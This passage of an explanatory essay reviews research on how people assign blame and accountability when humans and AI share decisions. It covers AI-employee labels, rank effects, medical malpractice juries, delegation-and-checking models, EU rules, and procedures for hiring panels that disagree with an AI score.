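Liu and Li stress that the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the chances to step in all changed together across the scenarios, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. No scenario gave the AI a percentage of the decision. The study's responsibility scale combines legal responsibility, accountability, blame and the duty to prevent errors, so it cannot show whether people thought the reviewer less blameworthy but still answerable.

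Liu and Li explored whether responsibility fell because the reviewer lost control or because the decision did not feel like the reviewer's own. But participants could practically read the answers in the scenarios. Someone who has just read that the reviewer only looked for procedural errors will naturally report that the reviewer had little control.

The study's records are also incomplete. Liu and Li could not establish why 18 of the 318 people they encountered dropped out, or whether any had already read a scenario. The dropouts are unlikely to explain such large differences, but they leave some doubt about the exact size of those differences.

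People trusted the AI slightly more when it had a bigger role in the decision, even though every scenario ended badly. They may have inferred that an AI with more to do must be more capable. There is little other evidence on whether an AI's share of a decision affects trust.

### An AI tool or an AI employee

In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, 813 HR and finance managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers kept the documents the same but varied their supposed source. Some managers read that they themselves had drafted the documents with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and some that a human employee called Alex had. Afterwards the managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and others.

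On average, the AI employee label had no significant effect on any main outcome. It did matter to managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51 points | 42 points |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 19 points | 27 points |
| Review accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
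| Asked for a second reviewer | 50% | 72% |

Review accuracy fell by 16%. This score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors, which is closer to the fall in the share of errors caught. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which describes the version of the paper published in July 2026, repeats the 16% figure. It also quotes Wiles's explanation that people who call their spreadsheet Steve may come to believe that Steve made the mistake.

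The evidence that the label shifted accountability is weaker than the evidence on checking. The researchers compared the label's effect in organisations with and without AI agents on the chart, to show that it mattered more in those with them. The difference was significant at the 5% level for review accuracy and at the 1% level for second reviews, but only at the 10% level for accountability. The subgroup with AI agents on the chart is also small. If it made up 23% of the 813 managers, as in the original survey, there were only about 60 managers in it for each of the three labels.

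The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but not the organisations where the managers worked. Organisations with AI agents on the organisation chart are larger on average, and their managers are more junior. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern. These explanations are therefore less likely, but others remain possible.

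The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the AI tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, reported to the manager and had written the drafts. Someone may reasonably feel less accountable for a subordinate's draft than for their own. If that explained the result, the human employee label should have had a similar effect, but in these organisations it did not reduce the managers' own share.

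Wiles, as reported by HRD, interprets the requests for a second reviewer as managers "kicking it down the road". That may be right, but the requests were often sensible. The experiment paid managers for requesting a second reviewer when they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them for requesting one when they had caught more. In organisations with AI agents on the organisation chart, the AI employee label raised the share of managers who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points. Managers checked less well under that label, and many seem to have known this.

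Krass writes that managers checked most carefully when they believed a person had done the work. In the draft paper, though, average accuracy was almost the same for the human employee as for the AI tool. The clearest contrast is with the AI employee, and it appears only in the subgroup.

### Whether the three results fit together

The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. In the first, the human's responsibility was higher with an AI partner than with a human one. In the second, it was lower when the AI had a bigger role. Suppose, with invented figures, that onlookers assigned 80% of the responsibility to a reviewer whose AI only searches documents, and 50% to one whose AI does most of the analysis. With a human assistant in the same two roles, the figures might be 65% and 35%. The reviewer's responsibility falls as the partner does more, but in either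 role it is higher with an AI than with a person.

The sizes of the results roughly fit this picture. If a rating of 1 on Liu and Li's scale means no responsibility, the reviewer had about 82% of the responsibility in the low scenario, 61% in the moderate one and 43% in the high one. Onlookers in the loan studies, who did not know what the AI had done, gave the human 64 or 65 of 100 points, so they may have pictured something like the moderate scenario.

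Perceived autonomy could explain both results, because people may see an AI as constrained by default but less so if it does most of the work. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found could reverse if an AI had broad authority or if procedures left the human little choice.

The experiment with managers partly supports this. In organisations without AI agents on their organisation chart, managers held themselves about 7 points more accountable when the drafts came from an AI employee than when they came from a human one. This matches the direction of the loan studies, but it may be due to chance. In organisations with AI agents on the chart, managers held themselves about 16 points less accountable with the AI employee. An official role may make an AI seem like somebody who can answer for its own work. These figures are approximate because they come from subtracting estimates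 in separate analyses.

None of the three experiments varied an assigned weight or involved a panel of several people, so they don't show whether, or by how much, raising the AI's weight on the hiring panel from 30% to 50% would reduce the blame on the panel's members. They do suggest that the effect would depend partly on what people believe the AI did and what the employer calls it.

### Rank, initiative and felt responsibility

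An AI's rank can affect how much blame people accept. In Gall and Stanton's experiment, 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone with recommendations from an AI teammate. Each participant held a two-star military rank. The AI had one, two or three stars and looked either human or machine-like, but its error rates were always the same. People accepted more recommendations from low-ranking and human-like teammates, and took more of the blame when a mission with them failed.

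The study was small, and because every participant met all six versions of the AI, some may have guessed the study's purpose. But earlier research that Gall and Stanton review found a similar pattern. People who failed at a task with a robot took more responsibility themselves if the robot was a subordinate or an equal, but put more on the robot if it was their supervisor. People treat human bosses in much the same way. In a study of a boss and an employee who carried out a company strategy together, the boss got more of the blame.

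In *The New Social Image* (2026), people also perceived human workers as more accountable when the AI working with them was less competent or less proactive. Proactivity mattered only if the AI was competent. Competence had a larger effect when people judged a colleague than when they judged themselves. A worker with an excellent AI may therefore still feel accountable for a result that colleagues attribute to the AI.

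These studies mostly concern the responsibility people assign to others or themselves when a researcher asks. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, instead focuses on a sense of responsibility, which means thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect others. It uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between this sense and legal and moral responsibility, and argues that companies attend to legal and moral responsibility but neglect the sense of responsibility.

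In a study of self-driving cars that the article describes, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take back control. Participants generally said they accepted responsibility for the car, but how much control they felt they had over events had no significant effect on whether they intended to step in if something went wrong. This is a reason for a hiring panel to rely on whether members open the CV rather than on their sincere promises to take responsibility for every decision.

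### Deciding in advance who answers

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers behind the experiment with managers, told Fortune (2026) that because an AI cannot be accountable, "some human person has to be responsible for that process". Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each AI agent a human owner and setting minimum standards for reviewing its work. If the hiring panel followed this advice, it would know before the first interview who would have to explain the mistake if the AI misread a CV.

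A named owner can also become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Suppose the company makes the HR manager responsible for the AI, but head office chose the system and set its weight at 30%, and only the AI's maker can change how it reads dates. She can explain a date error to the applicant but has no way to stop it happening again. An owner needs the authority to suspend the system, or at least to correct a score before it enters the total. The company could also divide responsibility among different people for tasks such as choosing the system, setting its weight and checking its facts.

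Accountability also depends on which choices people have to justify. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares workplaces in healthcare, finance and management. In healthcare, the AI assisted clinicians, who were expected to evaluate its suggestions and overrule them when necessary. In management, workers were expected to follow the AI's recommendations and had to justify departing from them.

Two panels could both give their AI a 30% weight but have different rules about when members must explain their decisions. If members must write an explanation only when they disagree with the AI, agreeing is safer for anyone worried about blame, and nobody has to explain a mistake everyone made by following the AI. A panel could avoid this by requiring a short reason for every decision, or for a random sample of them, regardless of how the AI scored the applicant.

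## When the people and the AI disagree

Suppose the AI scores an applicant 90 and the panel wants to reject her. The panel can follow the AI or override it, and the score can turn out to be right or wrong, so there are four cases. Most of the evidence on who takes the blame in each case comes from medicine, where juries often decide whether a professional acted reasonably.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
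|---|---|---|
| **People followed it** | Good result, but an adviser whose mistake the AI corrected loses trust | Bad result, with some blame for the professional |
| **People overrode it** | Bad result, with the most blame for the professional | Good result, so there is rarely a complaint |

Little is known about how people judge a doctor who rightly ignores bad AI advice, because mock-jury studies start with an injured patient and in these cases there usually isn't an injury.

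### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each person read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend drug doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

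Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with new samples. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts use juries.

| Who judged | Followed AI, gave standard dose | Followed AI, gave high dose | Overrode AI, gave standard dose | Overrode AI, gave high dose |
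|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a scale that ends at 7.)

In 2020, Americans judged doctors whose patients had been harmed. They rated a doctor who had followed the AI's advice 1.22 points higher than one who gave the same dose against its advice. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points, so following the AI mattered more to these potential jurors than following standard practice.

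By 2023, the advantage of following the AI had shrunk among Americans to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Perhaps people had become less impressed by AI. The samples may also differ, since the later study excluded nearly half of its US participants for failing checks or not finishing, compared with about a third in 2020.

Both papers conclude that rejecting unusual advice from an AI does not make a doctor legally safer. Tacconelli and colleagues go further and call the ratings for accepting and rejecting such advice statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference is probably smaller than half a standard deviation. A difference of less than that could still matter in a close trial.

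The researchers count the accepted advice as wrong and the rejected advice as right. This is a natural reading, but harm after a doctor rejects advice doesn't prove the advice would have worked. Participants also heard no expert witnesses, who in a real trial would argue about whether the doctor should have trusted the AI.

### Radiologists who miss what an AI found

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for a patient with bleeding in the brain:

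| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of an AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors heard how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist lowered the radiologist's risk by about 6 percentage points, while an AI that was right raised it by almost 19.

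Some of the extra blame is reasonable. If an AI found the bleed, the bleed was probably visible, and the radiologist had a warning. But jurors see only a case that ended badly. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 80 are false alarms. A radiologist who overrides all 80 false alarms and one real finding has made 80 correct decisions and one mistake, but the lawsuit covers only the mistake. Telling jurors how often the AI's flags are false alarms would help them judge how strong a warning the radiologist had.

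These experiments have no close equivalent in hiring, lending or management. In the bank-loan studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, for example, participants never learned whether the worker had followed or overruled the AI. The medical results may not apply in these fields, because a manager judging a subordinate knows her record and will work with her again.

A hiring panel also rarely learns when it has rejected someone who would have done well. If it hires someone the AI scored at 30 and he fails, everyone sees the failure, and the score is on file. A panel that fears blame therefore has more reason to defer to the AI's low scores than to its high ones. The same goes for lending, because the lender can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

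### When an AI corrects a human adviser

Following an AI that is right can also have a downside for a person if it means admitting a mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some of them, the adviser missed that a course they had picked was invalid. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or worked with an AI that flagged the mistake automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

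Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use the adviser again:

| How the checking worked | No mistake | Adviser made a mistake | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asked the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI checked automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Trust in the adviser also fell. On a scale from 1 to 100, it was 84.6 for advisers who worked alone and made no mistake, and 63.9 for those who made one and corrected it themselves. People trusted the AI about equally whether it had caught a mistake or had none to catch.

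Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction by an AI shows the client that the system works and that the adviser needed it. But advisers who found their own mistakes lost at least as much trust as those whom the AI corrected, so the mistake itself seems to reduce trust, whoever finds it. Trust fell least with automatic checking, but there were only about 26 people in each version and the differences between the drops were not statistically significant.

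The AI in the study was always right and gave no reasons or indication of its confidence, so participants had little to judge it by. Kim and colleagues conclude that clients still hold the human adviser responsible, but they inferred this from the trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility.

Suppose the HR manager on the hiring panel scores an applicant 45, and the AI then points out six years of experience that she overlooked. She should raise her score, but doing so shows her colleagues that she read the CV carelessly. If she cares a lot about what they think of her, she may look for reasons to keep the 45.

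### How unequal blame leads to deference

If people get more blame for wrongly overriding an AI than for wrongly following it, they have a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong. Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that a wrong override costs a panel member 10 units of blame and wrongly following the AI costs 4. She thinks the AI is wrong about an applicant with probability *p*, having already allowed for its track record (the log-odds weights for voting are one way to do that). Her expected blame is

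Overriding: 10 × (1 − *p*)

Following: 4 × *p*

Overriding is the safer choice only if *p* is above 10/14, or about 71%. If she cared only about getting a yes-or-no decision right, she would override whenever *p* was above 50%. When *p* is between 50% and 71%, she protects herself by following advice she believes is probably wrong.

The ratings of doctors give a rough idea of whether 10 to 4 is realistic. If a rating of 7 means no blame and each point below it is one unit of blame, Americans in 2020 gave 3.13 units to a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to use the standard dose and 1.23 to one who accepted it. The threshold is then 72%, almost the same as in the invented example. For advice to use the high dose, it is 56%. The 2023 ratings give only 59% and 52%, so the pressure to defer may be fairly weak. All these percentages depend on treating the scale as a measure of units of blame,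 which it was not designed to be.

People should sometimes require more than a 50% chance that the AI is wrong before overriding it. Missing a bleed in the brain can be far worse than taking a second look at a healthy patient, so a radiologist should often act on a warning that is probably false. Blame distorts these decisions when the difference in blame between the two errors is larger than the difference in harm.

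Experimental results don't fit the prediction well. In *Beyond AI advice* and the credit-rating studies, people mostly stuck to their own answers when the AI disagreed, and they overrode good advice too often, which is the opposite of deference. However, these participants were mostly anonymous and had no boss to face if they were wrong. In a real job, fear of blame might push a stubborn person to rely on the AI the right amount, or far too much.

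A direct test would ask panel members, before they decide, how sure they are that the AI is wrong. If those who expect to justify the outcome to a superior override the AI only when they are at least 70% sure, while the others do so at 50%, that would support the argument.

### Noticing that the AI is wrong

A panel can only override a mistake that it notices. If it notices 35% of the AI's mistakes and overrides the AI in 80% of those cases, it corrects 28% of all the AI's mistakes. Removing all fear of blame would raise this to 35% at most, because the panel still wouldn't disagree with the AI about the 65% it misses.

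Checking is easy to neglect even without an AI. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt case, verifying over a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The court had granted all of them, but the researchers found six with defects serious enough for rejection.

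In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a mathematical model to study when workers check an AI's work. A worker can do a task herself, have the AI do it and accept the result unchecked, or check the result first. If she catches an error, she redoes the task. She picks whatever is best for her, which may not be best for her employer.

In their main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 units to her and failure costs her 6. Take a worker for whom doing the task costs 1 unit of effort. Her expected payoffs without checking are

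Doing it herself: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5

Giving it to the AI unchecked: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

So she does the work herself unless checking makes delegation more attractive. If she puts in checking effort *s*, between 0 and 1, it costs her *s* units and she catches this share of the AI's errors:

1 − 1 / (1 + 2*αs*)

Here *α* is her checking ability. The payoff from delegating and checking rises with *α* and overtakes 3.5 at about *α* = 0.35.

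| Checking ability | What she does | AI errors she catches | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | Every task herself | none to catch | 75.0% |
| 0.36 | Delegates every task and checks | 35% | 74.3% |
| 0.60 | Delegates every task and checks | 50% | 78.1% |

(These figures come from the formula for catching errors. The paper's printed formula for the best checking effort doesn't match it.)

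Two workers with almost the same ability therefore behave completely differently. The switch is sudden because, in this model, if one task is worth delegating, all of them are. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes more gradual if each additional bit of delegation is harder than the last.

The worker with a checking ability of 0.36 gets slightly worse results than her colleague at 0.34, despite being slightly better at checking. Delegating saves her effort, but she doesn't catch enough errors to make up for the AI's lower accuracy. Her employer is better off with the AI only if her checking ability is above about 0.39.

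A more accurate AI can also make results worse. Suppose a worker has a checking ability of 0.1, so checking isn't worth her time, and the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. Letting the AI do the task unchecked now gives her a payoff of 3.8, more than the 3.5 from doing it herself. She therefore stops doing the work herself, and the share of correct results falls from 75% to 70%.

Blaming people less for following the AI has a similar effect. If a failure lowers her payoff by 6 when the mistake is her own but by only 4 when it is the AI's, delegating without checking gives her a payoff of 3.8, even with the original AI. The share of correct results then falls to 65%. Unequal blame can thus discourage people from looking for mistakes as well as from acting on the ones they find.

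Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the jumps visible, and their model assumes that workers know how good they and the AI are. They also applied the model to the records of one clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician got 17 of 38 cases fully right. With the AI's output, the clinician got 15 fully right and spent about a third less time per case. This is the pattern that the model predicts can happen, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

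One way to get people to check an AI's recommendations more is to make checking easier. The AI assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for debt cases links each recommendation to quotes or tables in the court files, so a reviewer can look at the evidence in seconds. Law students who used it caught most of its mistakes, although they accepted some that students working alone got right. Students caught 17 of 18 requests for judgments that didn't match the original complaint with the assistant, and 11 without it. They did no better on unproven addresses, catching 12 of 19 with it and 13 without it. The study compared the assistant with no AI, so it can't show how much the links helped.

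An employer can also reward checking directly if it can see who checks. In the model, a small reward leads more workers to check and leaves fewer of them producing worse results than they would without AI. A hiring panel could similarly count the time members spend on an applicant's file as part of their job rather than as a delay.

### When a human formally decides but follows the score

Under European law, how much a score influences a decision matters, as well as who signs the decision. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

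The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits decisions that seriously affect a person and are based only on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can then ask for a human to review the decision. A hiring panel that approves whatever the AI recommends may therefore fall under these rules, even with three human members. It is less clear whether the rules cover a panel that gives the AI's score a weight of 30%. That would probably depend on how often the score settles the outcome.

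The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate job applicants as high-risk. Makers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them and disregard or reverse their output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

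Neither law settles whether a person was wrong to override an AI in a particular case. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following an incorrect AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has reportedly received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

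### Procedures for handling disagreement

The best-tested procedure is for people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In a follow-up to the study of radiologists, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, and missed the bleed both times. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% of the jurors sided with the patient in the first version and 52.9% in the second. When no AI was involved, 56.3% did.

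Reading the scan twice removed roughly all of the extra blame for overriding the AI. It didn't help the patient, because the researchers wrote the story so that the radiologist was wrong both times. Jurors may have blamed the radiologist less because a second reading looks like more care. This is more likely than AuntMinnie's explanation that they were punishing doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, since the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. According to the medical news outlet AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

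On the hiring panel, members would write down their scores before opening the AI's, then record any change. The evidence that this improves decisions is mostly indirect and comes from studies in which combining separate judgements worked better than giving people advice. But it has the practical advantage that a member who has written 45 can't overlook that the AI gave 90. Asking members to tick "agree" or "disagree" after they see the AI's score is no substitute, since Humr and Canan found that this step made people more willing to delegate even to a poor AI.

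There is much less evidence for written reasons. In a 2026 opinion article that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites with approval, Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the AI made it. This advice doesn't come from an experiment, but the blame calculation shows why the rule should cover both choices. If writing a reason takes 1 unit of effort and only overrides require one, the panel member in the earlier example overrides the AI when she is at least 79% sure it is wrong, up from 71%. If both choices require a reason, the threshold stays at 71%.

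After their "AI employee" experiment, Wiles and colleagues recommend having a named owner, which is also untested as a way of settling disagreements. An owner could help with cases that no formula resolves, such as an applicant whom all three panel members scored below 50 and the AI scored 90. Before the panel votes, the owner could check whether the AI misread the CV or the panel missed something in it. The owner would need the authority to postpone the vote.
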